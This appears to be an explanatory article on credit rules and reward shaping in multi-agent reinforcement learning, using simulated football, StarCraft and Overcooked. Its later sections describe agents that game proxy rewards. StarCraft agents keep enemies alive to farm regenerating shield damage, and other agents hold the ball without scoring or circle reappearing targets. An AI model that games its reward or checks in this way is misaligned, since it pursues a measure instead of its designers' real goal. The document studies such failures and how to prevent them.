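# How hand-written credit rules fail in multi-agent training: possession, proximity and other stand-ins for the team's goal

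## What is credit assignment, and where can a hand-written rule enter it?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a result. It is central to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. When several agents learn as a team, the training method must also determine whose actions led to the result, because that determines how strongly it reinforces each agent's actions.

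Designers can let the training program estimate each agent's contribution from data, or they can assign credit with a credit rule, a fixed formula written in advance from what they know about the task. In simulated football, the rule might favour the player with the ball or the player nearest to the goal. Credit rules are easy to read, take little computation, and use human knowledge before the agents have learned anything. But they can also pull training away from the team objective, which is what the designers want, such as goals scored or matches won.

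### How a single agent learns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, the positions of the players and the ball) and picks an action, such as a pass or a shot. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

The agent tries to maximize its rewards over time, not just the next one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), defines the usual aim as the highest expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a goal 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as a goal now.

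Many methods for a single agent assign credit to past actions by learning a value estimate, written Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. After each step, the agent compares that estimate with a better-informed figure, the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Training adjusts the estimate to shrink the gap between the two, called the error. A goal first raises the value of the shot, then, over further episodes, the value of the pass before the shot, and so on backwards.

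### A team with one reward

Three attackers share a reward, so each receives 1 whenever their team scores. In one attack, the left winger wins the ball and passes to the striker. The right winger runs wide and draws the only defender away, and the striker scores. All three receive 1, and training reinforces whatever each of them just did.

Suppose that in the next attack the right winger stands still, the defender happens to slip, and the striker scores again. All three players receive 1 again, and this time training makes the right winger more likely to stand still. The reward is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself distinguish the useful run from standing still.

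Albrecht and colleagues make the same point with three robots that all try to pick up food at the same moment. Two of them succeed by lifting together, the third is too weak to lift anything, and all three receive a reward of 1. A person watching can see which robots did the work, but a learning agent has only the states, actions and reward, and would need a detailed understanding of how the world works to reach the same conclusion. The reward wrongly reinforces the weak robot's attempt to lift and also its earlier steps towards the food.

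Credit assignment is hard partly because an agent that estimates values only for its own actions can't account for what the others did. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so such an agent would estimate rock's average value as zero. Estimating a value for every combination of actions would fix this, but the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. With six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776.

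One result is the lazy agent, which contributes little because it gets no useful learning signal or because it is rewarded for others' work. The right winger who stands still is lazy for the second reason. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how the learning signal can also fail. In a two-player football team rewarded for goals, one player becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse outcomes on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that would close the gap. They saw the same pattern in a simple experiment where one program controlled both agents and settled on a policy with one agent active and the other idle.

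### Where researchers test this

Most of the research uses simulated games, where the team objective is easy to count. Four of them recur.

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) introduced a physics-based 3D simulator of eleven-a-side football. A full match lasts 3,000 time steps, and a team gets +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. In one of the shorter drills, three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper.

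*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, while the game's scripted AI commands the enemy. The objective is to maximize the share of battles won.

In Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen and must prepare and deliver dishes together. One commonly used layout, Forced Coordination, puts a counter between two cooks, so one has to pass ingredients across to the other.

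In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can collect an item only if its members stand next to it, act at the same time, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level.

### Splitting the team's value among its members

Value decomposition is a widely used response to the shared-reward problem. Each agent i keeps its own estimate, Q_i, which depends only on what that agent has seen and done. A combined estimate, Q_tot, represents the team's expected return. In the simplest version, from Sunehag and colleagues, Q_tot is the sum of the individual estimates.

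Training compares Q_tot with the team's reward and passes the resulting error back through the sum into every Q_i, so no agent needs its own reward. If the right winger's run helps, goals will follow more often when the winger runs than when the winger stands still. The winger's estimate is best placed to absorb that difference because it is the one that takes the winger's action as an input. Albrecht and colleagues write, cautiously, that an agent's estimate *should* come to approximate its contribution. The sum also makes it easy to choose a joint action. It is largest when each of its terms is largest, so if every agent picks the action with its own highest Q_i, together they pick the joint action that Q_tot rates best.

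A plain sum treats all agents alike. A more general form gives each a mixing weight that can change with the state:

Q_tot = w₁(s)Q₁ + w₂(s)Q₂ + w₃(s)Q₃ + b(s)

where b(s) is an adjustment that depends on the state alone. Training can learn the combination from data, as when Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a second network with non-negative weights that depend on the state. Or the combination can stay fixed, as when Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, replace that network with a short written formula.

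### Three ways to write down the same belief

Suppose a designer believes that the player with the ball matters most. The designer could give the team a bonus reward of 0.1 each time it wins possession. The designer could also assign that whole bonus to the player who holds the ball, instead of sharing it among the team. A third option is to give no bonus for possession and make the ball-holder's Q_i count for more in Q_tot.

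These rules act on different parts of training and fail in different ways, though all of them might be called "giving credit for possession". A bonus changes what the team pursues. Dividing the bonus among players can change what each player pursues while the team total stays the same. Mixing weights change how training fits the errors but leave every reward unchanged.

### Adding a bonus to the reward

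Designers add bonuses because the real reward is often too rare to learn from. In football, untrained agents that move at random hardly ever get the ball past a defence and a goalkeeper, so a reward for goals alone may stay at zero for a long time. An extra reward for some intermediate event is called a shaping reward. Kurach and colleagues include one in their football simulator, which divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal and gives 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each. The StarCraft battles use a shaping reward by default, giving agents points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend this over the simpler option of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so that researchers can compare results fairly.

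With a bonus for possession near the goal, the agents maximise the sum of the real reward and the bonus. The bonus is there because such possession tends to lead to goals, but the agents receive it whether or not goals follow. Possession has become a proxy, a measurable quantity that training uses in place of the team objective. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Possession and goals go together among teams that are trying to score, but a team that earns enough from possession can keep the ball and never shoot.

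How much a team can gain this way depends on how the bonus is designed. The football bonus is given only once per region in each episode and totals at most 1, the value of a single goal, so circling with the ball earns little. A team that scores also receives the bonus for any regions it skipped, so it loses none of the bonus by scoring from long range.

Overcooked's built-in bonuses are looser. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studied a version in which a cook earns 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The cook gets the 5 whether or not the soup matches the order, and the cooks can start the pot before the recipe is complete. In the paper's Forced Coordination task, only a soup with three onions earned the delivery reward of 20. After training with the built-in bonuses, the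 cooks delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, but none was valid, and 386 contained only one onion. The pickup bonus may not explain all of this, because the built-in scheme also gives each bonus only to the cook who performs the act, which is a separate design choice.

### Dividing a bonus among the agents

Urgun and Gungor write agent i's training reward as an equal share of the task reward plus a bonus specific to that agent. The designer can use this bonus to move credit from one agent to another without changing the total.

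For example, in the same kitchen, one cook can reach the pot and the other can reach the onions. Under one scheme, putting an ingredient in the pot earns the cook at the pot 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. Under another, the cook at the pot earns 6 and the supplier nothing. The team receives 6 either way, so a designer who checked only the team's reward would see no difference. But only the first scheme gives the supplier a bonus for handing over an onion.

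A possession bonus in football raises the same issue. If the three attackers share it equally, a player loses none of it by passing. If the ball-holder gets all of it, a player who passes also gives the receiver any bonus still to come.

Division rules can also be conventions built into the environment. According to Albrecht and colleagues, agents who collect an item together in the standard version of Level-Based Foraging split its reward in proportion to their levels. A level-2 agent and a level-1 agent who collect a level-3 item get two thirds and one third of the reward, although neither could have collected it alone.

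How the reward is split among agents affects training only if the learning method keeps their rewards separate. Many cooperative methods sum the rewards and train on the total, which is the same for the 4.5–1.5 split and the 6–0 split.

### Setting the mixing weights

The formula from Li and colleagues is one credit rule that works through mixing weights. A large language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote it as a few lines of code from a description of the task, so it is not strictly hand-written. But like a rule a human designer would write, it is a fixed formula built from domain knowledge, and it contains both a possession term and proximity terms.

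Their football formula, for three attackers against a defender and a keeper, first gives each player a raw score. If the team has the ball between 0.19 and 0.99 units from the opponent's goal, the ball-holder gets 10 × (1 − d), where d is the ball's distance from that goal. At other distances, the holder gets 1. Teammates without the ball get 1/(1 + their distance from the goal). When the opponents have the ball, every player gets 1/(1 + their distance from the ball). The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, exaggerating large gaps.

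When the ball is 0.3 units from the goal, the holder's raw score is 7, while no teammate can score above 1. Softmax exaggerates this gap, giving the holder more than 99% of the weight wherever the others are standing. The correction to each Q_i is proportional to that agent's weight, so the winger whose run opened up the defence receives well under 1% of it at that moment.

No player receives a reward for position or possession, although Li and colleagues caption one part of the formula "rewards offensive positioning with possession". The team still gets the same reward from the environment. Because softmax weights are always positive, raising any Q_i raises Q_tot, so each agent can still choose its own best action without working against the team estimate.

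A poor set of weights therefore fits some players' estimates closely to the outcome and leaves others almost unchanged, without giving any player a direct reason to hog the ball. The weights move with the ball, so every attacker who gets it near the goal is corrected at some point, but mostly for what that attacker does while holding it. Runs off the ball get little correction in those moments, and an agent that seldom receives the ball could become lazy for lack of a signal.

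## Why do possession and proximity look like good guides, and why do they fail as targets?

A possession bonus and a heavy mixing weight for the ball-holder both rest on the belief that football teams with more of the ball tend to win, which is true over a season. The CIES Football Observatory, a Swiss research group, found that the 70 champions of 35 leagues over two seasons averaged 57% of possession, and only seven won the title with less than half. For five seasons of the English Premier League, *Possession in motion* reports a correlation of 0.74 between a team's possession and its points per game, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

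Those figures compare strong teams with weak ones. But a designer who rewards agents for possession assumes that the same team will do better if it has the ball more.

### The same team with more of the ball

In *Modelling relationships between match events and match outcome in elite football*, Liu, Hopkins and Gómez Ruano (2016) separated these two questions. They modelled the results of 320 of the 380 matches in the 2012–13 season of Spain's first division, leaving out the 60 decided by three goals or more.

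Teams with more possession over a season won more close matches, but a given team tended to lose more often when it had more of the ball than usual. A team whose average possession was typically high (one standard deviation above the mean) won about 1.7 more of every 10 close matches than a team whose average was typically low (99% confidence limits ±1.4). When a team had a lot of the ball by its own standards, it lost about 1.2 more matches in every 10 than when it had little (±1.0). Both effects are small, and neither estimate is precise.

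Differences in team strength do not explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues sorted teams into three groups by final league position and repeated the within-team analysis for all nine pairings of team and opponent. More possession clearly went with worse results in six of the nine pairings and with better results in none. Shots on target were a much better guide. Teams won 3.4 more of every 10 matches when their count was typically high, by their own standards, than when it was typically low.

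The most likely reason is the score. A team that goes ahead can defend deeper and wait to counter-attack, which gives the ball to its opponents, while a team that falls behind keeps the ball in search of an equaliser. Possession in a match is then partly a result of the score as well as a cause of it. The pattern extends beyond one Spanish season. Across five European leagues, possession predicted how well teams did overall but predicted single matches poorly after allowing for team quality and home advantage.

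Other data suggest the opposite. *Possession Zone as a Performance Indicator in Football* examined top European national teams in matches on neutral grounds between sides of similar strength, and found that they had the longest possessions while winning. *Possession in motion* also cites recent studies in which leading teams had more of the ball, and suggests that more teams may now build their play around possession.

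Teams with more possession won more matches than their opponents at one recent World Cup but not at another. According to FIFA's *#Possession analysis* (2023), teams with more possession won 23 matches at the men's tournament in 2022, and teams with less won 26. At the women's tournament in 2023, the split was 38 to 13. These counts don't adjust for how good the teams were. *Effect of team quality on offensive playing style and ball possessions development* reports that teams ranked in the world's top ten had longer possessions with more passes at the same women's tournament, so a good part of the 38 to 13 split may reflect strong teams beating weak ones.

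*Why Does Soccer Performance Research Disagree?* (2026), a critical review, attributes such contradictions partly to studies that ignore the score or the opponent's quality, and partly to differences in how studies define success.

### What a bonus can and can't change

Possession could be linked to winning for at least three reasons: skilled players both keep the ball and score goals, the score affects which team tries to keep the ball, and having the ball in a good place creates chances. A possession bonus raises possession directly, so it helps only to the extent that having the ball creates chances. None of the match studies isolates that effect, because no teams were randomly assigned to hold the ball for longer.

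A possession bonus can still help early in training. A team can't score without the ball, so untrained agents must at some point learn to win it, and the bonus can teach them to do that. The bonus becomes a problem later, when the team can already keep the ball and each further second of possession adds less to its chances of scoring.

*Possession in motion* argues that possession is worth more near the opponent's goal and when players move well to create space. On that view, the formula from Li and colleagues, which gives extra weight to possession near goal, uses a better measure than plain possession share, but it still ignores the players who create the space.

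Proximity raises the same problem of cause and effect. A good striker is often close to goal when the ball arrives, largely because teammates have moved it there and spread the defence. An agent that stands next to the goal from kick-off copies the striker's position without the play that made it useful.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

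Regressional failure comes from picking the team that ranks highest on an imperfect measure. Suppose a designer trains 100 teams and keeps the one with the most possession in a few test matches. Its possession is high partly because it plays well and partly for reasons unrelated to scoring, such as luck with loose balls. If these two parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across teams, the winner's real quality is on average only half as far above the mean as its measured possession. This gap grows as the designer tests more teams. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that search for research results, which is that ranking more candidates makes the score more likely to overrate the top one.

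This is the mildest of the four, since the chosen team is still better than average. It also applies more to choosing between finished teams than to learning, because training averages over a great many matches and most of the luck cancels out.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Professional teams mostly have between 40% and 65% of the ball, and what analysts know about possession comes from that range. That knowledge is no guide to a team with 95%, which could reach that figure by passing among its own defenders all match. Proximity to the ball has the same weakness. It's useful for one or two players to be close to the ball, but if all eleven chase it, nobody is free to receive a pass. Cooperative training is very prone to this failure because agents keep pushing the measure up for as long as doing so increases their reward,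 and so reach situations the designer has never seen.

Causal failure happens when a measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Most of the football evidence above points to this risk. If strong teams have the ball because they are strong, rewarding a weak team for having the ball won't make it strong. Cooperative training can fail in the same way, because a bonus is an intervention on the measure.

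Adversarial failure requires another party with a different goal that exploits the measure. In football, an opponent might notice that a team always chases possession, let it have the ball in harmless areas, and wait to counter-attack. This kind of failure fits cooperative training poorly, because when all the agents share one reward and the opponents follow a fixed script, there is no other party with its own goal. The agents may find a loophole, but they do so by maximising the reward they were given, as the designer intended them to. Adversarial failure becomes relevant if the opponents are also learning or if teammates compete for separate bonuses.

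### When can a proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe no matter how hard an agent optimises it. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π earns under the real reward, and P(π) for its return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

P(π′) > P(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

so that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the real return.

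They proved that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, mixing its actions in any proportions, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward rates every policy equally, which makes it useless for training. A football reward of goals plus possession will usually rank some policies differently from goals alone, which makes it hackable. The proof depends on the agent's freedom to mix actions. If the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, a useful proxy can differ from the real reward and still be unhackable.

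The theorem is about one agent, and a team whose members act separately can't produce every probability distribution over joint actions. For example, three players who can't coordinate their random choices can't arrange for exactly one of them, chosen at random, to run forward. But the theorem does apply to a single learning player if the other players' policies stay fixed and the learner can see the full state of the game.

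However, hackability only means that a harmful switch exists somewhere among the possible policies, and training may not make that switch.

### Why the real return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) examines the path that training takes and offers a geometric explanation. A made-up football example shows how it works.

Suppose a team has three ways to attack. If it takes a quick shot, it keeps the ball for 10 seconds and scores 1 goal per 100 attacks. If it builds up patiently, it keeps the ball for 50 seconds and scores 10 goals per 100 attacks. If it holds the ball without shooting, it keeps it for 60 seconds and never scores. At first, 90% of the team's attacks are quick shots and 10% are build-ups, and training rewards it only for time on the ball.

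The average of the three times is 40 seconds. Quick shots are 30 seconds below it, build-ups 10 above and holding 20 above. The steepest way to increase possession is therefore to replace every three quick shots with one build-up and two holds, until no quick shots are left. After that, the only way to gain more possession is to replace build-ups with holds.

| Point in training | Quick shots | Build-ups | Holds | Possession per attack | Goals per 100 attacks |
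|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 0% | 14 seconds | 1.9 |
| No quick shots left | 0% | 40% | 60% | 56 seconds | 4.0 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60 seconds | 0 |

The team's goals more than double as its possession time rises by 42 seconds, then fall to zero as possession rises by another 4 seconds. A designer who checked the team halfway through training would conclude that the possession reward was working.

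In the general version, a policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in the same space. While training moves inside the solid, following the proxy also raises the real return if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When training reaches a face, it has to slide along that face. Its new direction can be more than 90 degrees away from the real reward, and then the real return falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the example, training reaches a face when the quick shots run out.

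Whether a proxy leads to a turn like this depends on the angle between the rewards and on the shape of the solid, which depends on the rules of the game. If holding the ball had lasted only 40 seconds, the same training would have ended with the team playing only build-ups and scoring 10 goals per 100 attacks.

### Correlation with the current policy is not enough

A designer rarely knows the angle between the two rewards, but may know how well the proxy tracks the real reward in matches that some existing team has already played. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) builds a definition on this, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends that definition.

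The definition of reward hacking starts from a reference policy, such as the team's current policy. A proxy is r-correlated with the real reward if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises such a proxy and gets a lower real return than the reference policy did.

The reference here is the starting team in the table, which uses only quick shots and build-ups. The type of attack with more possession also has the higher scoring rate, so if we assign each type its average number of goals, the correlation between possession and goals is 1. Holding the ball can't lower that correlation because this team never does it, but training on possession still ends with no goals.

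The definition also allows more decline than the table might suggest. A team that falls from 4.0 goals to 2.5 has got worse, but by this definition it isn't reward hacking yet, because it still scores more than the 1.9 it started with.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, larger when the correlation is weaker. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the agent against the worst real reward that would be consistent with the correlation. They proved that the gain in real return over the reference policy is at least

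r·E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

where E is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference average, and the gain is in standard deviations of the real reward. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. To calculate it, divide the square of each action's new share by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. An action that goes from rare to common therefore adds a great deal.

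The guarantee holds only if the real reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. The team in the table breaks the second condition as soon as it starts to hold the ball.

Suppose instead that the reference team already held the ball in 1% of its attacks, with 9% build-ups and 90% quick shots. The correlation would then be about 0.90. For the middle row of the table, χ² is about 37 and the formula guarantees a gain of 0.85 standard deviations. For a team that only holds the ball, χ² is 99 and the formula gives −0.70, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. A few examples of the bad behaviour are enough to make the guarantee informative, but the reference data must include them.

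Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method in five simulated environments and got better worst-case returns than with the earlier penalty. The designer still has to estimate or assume the correlation, and possession in football shows how much it can depend on which matches are included.

### The StarCraft team that stopped winning

A StarCraft case from 2021 shows the rise and fall in a real training run. The agents received points for damage because damage usually leads to victory, so the reward was the same kind of stand-in as possession or proximity.

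Before any rescaling, the StarCraft benchmark's default reward gave the team one point for each point of damage to the enemy, 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning. Damage counted whether it reduced a unit's health or its shield. Units of the Protoss race have a shield that absorbs damage before they lose health. Samvelyan and colleagues note that the shield can grow back if the unit takes no new damage.

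In the battle 3s_vs_5z, three agents each control a Stalker, which shoots from a distance. They face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand and beat Stalkers at close range. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the agents can win only by shooting, retreating while the Zealots give chase, and killing them one after another. This takes at least 100 time steps, and the battle counts as a defeat if the time limit runs out first.

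Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing all five Zealots without letting any shield recover earns 750 points for damage, 50 for the kills and 200 for the win, or 1,000 in total. But if the Stalkers back off until all five shields have fully recovered and then destroy the shields again, they earn another 250 points. That is as much as they get for the five kills and the win, and they can repeat it until time runs out.

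*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in tests of a new training method, MA-Trace, on all 14 battles in the benchmark. After a short period of training on 3s_vs_5z, the agents won almost every time. Later, their average return rose quickly, while their win rate dropped and became unstable. The agents had learned to get more reward by keeping the Zealots alive. At the end of training, the median win rate over ten runs was 0%.

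The agents had been winning earlier, so inability to win can't explain that result. The reward also doesn't seem to have been a bad guide in general, since MA-Trace finished with median win rates between 78% and 100% on the other 13 battles. Five of those battles also had Protoss enemies with shields that grow back, and MA-Trace won at least 85% of the time on them. One plausible reason for the difference is that winning 3s_vs_5z already requires the agents to shoot and run away for long stretches, and the exploit uses the same skill without the kill at the end.

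Some of the other methods that Zawalski and colleagues list for comparison didn't fail this way. Two won 100% of the time on the same battle, and the method from Rashid and colleagues won 98%. So the reward made the exploit possible but not certain. The paper doesn't establish why MA-Trace found the exploit when those methods did not. MA-Trace's runs were long, typically about 300 million time steps over three days, and a run stopped early would have looked like a success.

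The behaviour appeared with more than one training method. Mikayel Samvelyan, the benchmark's lead author, recalls that agents trained by the original team did the same thing. Even when they could finish off Protoss units, they let the shields recover and then attacked again, in a cycle. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems. A patch later closed the loophole, but Dharna and colleagues write that agents then found a way to break the simulator itself.

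The same collection retells an older case with a single agent. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, designers used the game's score as the reward, which included points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer can't judge a reward without also looking at the environment. Points for hitting a target are harmless if each target can be hit only once, and points for damage would have been much safer if the shields had stayed down.

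In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the StarCraft failure is closest to the extremal kind. Up to about 1,000 points, a team can raise its return by fighting better, which also wins battles. Beyond that, it can gain more points only by damaging shields that have regenerated. Maximizing the reward didn't require losing, though. In theory, the highest-scoring plan would be to keep the Zealots alive until just before the time limit and then kill them all, collecting the win bonus as well. That finish is hard to time, and an agent that misses it still keeps the points it has already collected.

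The way the benchmark divided credit did not cause the Stalkers to keep the Zealots alive. All three Stalkers received the same team reward, so none could earn a private bonus at the others' expense. A perfect credit assignment method would have measured exactly how much each Stalker contributed to the damage, and would have trained the team to keep the Zealots alive even more efficiently.

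## What happens when a possession or proximity bonus is added to the reward?

In an early attempt to train a robot footballer, goals were rare, so the designers also rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. The case became a standard warning about reward design. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how the rewards for touching the ball add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring.

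The story probably first appeared in print in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Writers usually credit it to David Andre, who worked on simulated football at Berkeley in the late 1990s. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, which matters as much as its size.

Andre's own football team used a scoring scheme that prevented the trick. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred teams of eleven programs over many generations and kept the teams with the best scores. Getting near the ball could add at most a thousandth of a point to a score, and kicking it at most a hundredth. Keeping the ball in the opponents' half was worth up to a tenth, a goal was worth a full point, and winning was worth far more. Each item outweighed all the smaller ones combined. A kick also counted only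 if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot earned nothing.

Such tiny bonuses work in evolution because evolution only has to rank finished teams, and a thousandth of a point can separate two teams that never score. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the size of each reward, and random variation in its returns could easily hide a bonus that small. Designers who use reinforcement learning therefore tend to choose larger bonuses.

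### How many goals is a bonus worth?

Most football projects give a reward of 1 for a goal, so it is easy to express their other rewards in goals. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained ten outfield players together for full matches in Google's football simulator. *Diversity is Strength* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used the same simulator to build a system that won both the five-a-side and the eleven-a-side track of a 2022 competition. *Enhancing football simulation performance in deep reinforcement learning*, a bachelor's thesis by van Dommele, mapped where 474 assists in real matches began and ended, and rewarded agents for having the ball in those places. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), from the games company Electronic Arts, used a simpler simulator and much larger bonuses.

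| Project | Bonus | Worth in goals |
|---|---|---|
| Kurach and colleagues | 0.1 for first having the ball in each of ten regions | At most 1 per episode |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.0001 per step of team possession | At most 0.3 per match |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.05 per successful pass, perhaps only before a goal | 20 passes equal a goal |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.0003 per step of holding the ball | At most 0.9 per match |
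| Sun and colleagues | 0.2 for gaining the ball, −0.2 for losing it | 5 gains equal a goal, before losses |
| van Dommele | Up to 0.001 per step with the ball, depending on position | At most 3 per match |
| van Dommele | Up to 0.1 per pass, depending on where it ends | 10 passes equal a goal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.8 for gaining the ball, −0.8 for losing it | Each gain is worth 0.8, before losses |

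The match totals are for a team that has the ball for all 3,000 steps, which no real opponent would allow. In TiZero, whatever one side earns the other loses, so the opponents' possession counts against the team. If one side or the other always has the ball, a team with 60% of possession gains a net bonus worth only 0.06 goals over a match. Sun and colleagues also give a reward of 2 for a win, so a goal that decides a match is worth far more than any bonus for keeping the ball.

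TiZero's largest per-step reward term is a penalty of 0.001 for players who bunch together, ten times the size of the possession bonus. A team that bunched for a whole match would lose reward worth three goals. The penalty works like a proximity term in reverse, discouraging the whole team from chasing the ball.

Lin and colleagues give TiZero a bonus of 0.05 for a "successful pass before a goal", which is ambiguous. If the phrase means only passes that set up a goal, the bonus hardly matters, because TiZero averaged 1.3 assists a match, worth about 0.07 goals, and no team could collect the bonus without scoring. If it means any successful pass, TiZero's 19.2 passes a match were worth up to 0.96 goals, and a team could earn that much without shooting.

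In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2026), Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues rebuilt TiZero and rewarded every successful pass. But they had no access to the original code and had to guess many details, so we can't be sure from their version what Lin and colleagues did.

### Where the bonuses helped

Zhao and colleagues found that a possession bonus helped a lot in one-against-one matches. They trained an agent using DQN, a method that learns value estimates, and rewarded it only for goals. Against the game's scripted opponent, it scored 22% of the goals and had the ball 36% of the time. It had learned to score in easy situations but not to defend. When they added 0.8 for winning the ball and −0.8 for losing it, a DQN agent learned to chase the opponent, take the ball and shoot. It scored 80% of the goals and had the ball 65% of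 the time.

The possession bonus helped early in training, as designers hope it will. It led to many more goals even though it was almost as large as the reward for scoring one.

Van Dommele's bonus also helped in short drills. After a million training steps on the drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, the agent's average goal difference was 0.53, compared with 0.09 for an agent that Google's researchers had trained on goals alone. Gains in two counter-attacking drills were smaller. Ten well-placed passes could earn as much as a goal, so the agent could have collected reward by passing instead of scoring, but it still scored more often.

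In full matches at medium difficulty, van Dommele's agent had a goal difference of −1.29, worse than Google's agents, which had −0.71 when rewarded for goals alone and −0.29 with the ten-region bonus. Google's agents had trained for four times as long, so the comparison doesn't establish that the new bonus caused the worse result.

A bonus can also stop agents from crowding the ball. In *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023) trained four defenders, playing with a stationary goalkeeper, to stop six scripted attackers. They compared a reward based only on goal difference with one that also included a term for the attackers' control of space. At every step, they estimated how likely the attackers were to control each part of the pitch, multiplied that by how dangerous the ball would be there, and added up the results.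 The lower the total, the higher the defenders' reward.

With the extra reward, the average goal difference against the strongest attackers was −0.15 per episode, compared with −0.40 without it. The gap between the two was smaller against weaker attackers. In one episode that Gu and colleagues describe, the defenders trained on goals alone all rushed at the player with the ball and left open space behind them for another attacker. Those trained with the extra reward kept one central defender back while the other challenged for the ball.

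So agents can learn to chase the ball without any proximity bonus. Winning the ball sometimes prevents a goal, and a rare reward gave the defenders little information about when chasing was a mistake. The reward for space did better because it depended on all the players' positions and on how dangerous each area was. But Gu and colleagues didn't test whether a team trained this way could also attack.

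### Where more possession didn't mean more goals

Zhao and colleagues also trained an agent with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly. The agent received the same rewards and faced the same scripted opponent as the successful DQN agent, but it learned to take the ball and wander around its own half until time ran out. The opponent was scripted not to chase a player who had the ball in that half, so the agent kept possession and neither side scored.

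The penalty for losing the ball may have made this worse. If a missed shot gives the ball away and we ignore everything afterwards, a shot with a probability p of scoring is worth p − 0.8(1 − p), which is negative unless p is above about 44%. Keeping the ball carries no penalty. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve, and point to the opponent's script as a reason for it. When they trained PPO against the DQN agent with the same rewards, it stopped wandering and scored 86% of the goals with only 55% of possession.

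Their two-against-two matches allow a more direct comparison. One agent learned while a script controlled its teammate and both opponents. When the learning agent received 0.8 for winning the ball itself and −0.8 for losing it, its team scored 74% of the goals with 48% of possession. Zhao and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.8 whenever the teammate lost the ball. The team's possession rose to 58%, but its share of the goals fell to 66%. The agent now defended more and passed to its teammate to score, as the researchers intended. They report no variation between training runs, so the drop of eight percentage points could be partly chance.

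The same bonus failed when it counted every gain and loss of possession by the agent's team. The agent learned neither to attack nor to defend, and the team lost overall. When Zhao and colleagues trained two agents together under a single policy with team rewards, none of the methods they tried produced anything useful either. A possession bonus may not give even the early help it gave in one-against-one play.

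Sun and colleagues used a possession bonus to make a team more cautious. Their main system received rewards for goals, wins and changes of possession. They periodically copied it and trained the copy further with an extra reward of 0.0003 for each step it held the ball. In 100 matches against a common opponent, the copy held the ball longer than the other three versions tested and was the least likely to pass. The main system scored the most goals, although it did not lead in possession, passes or shots.

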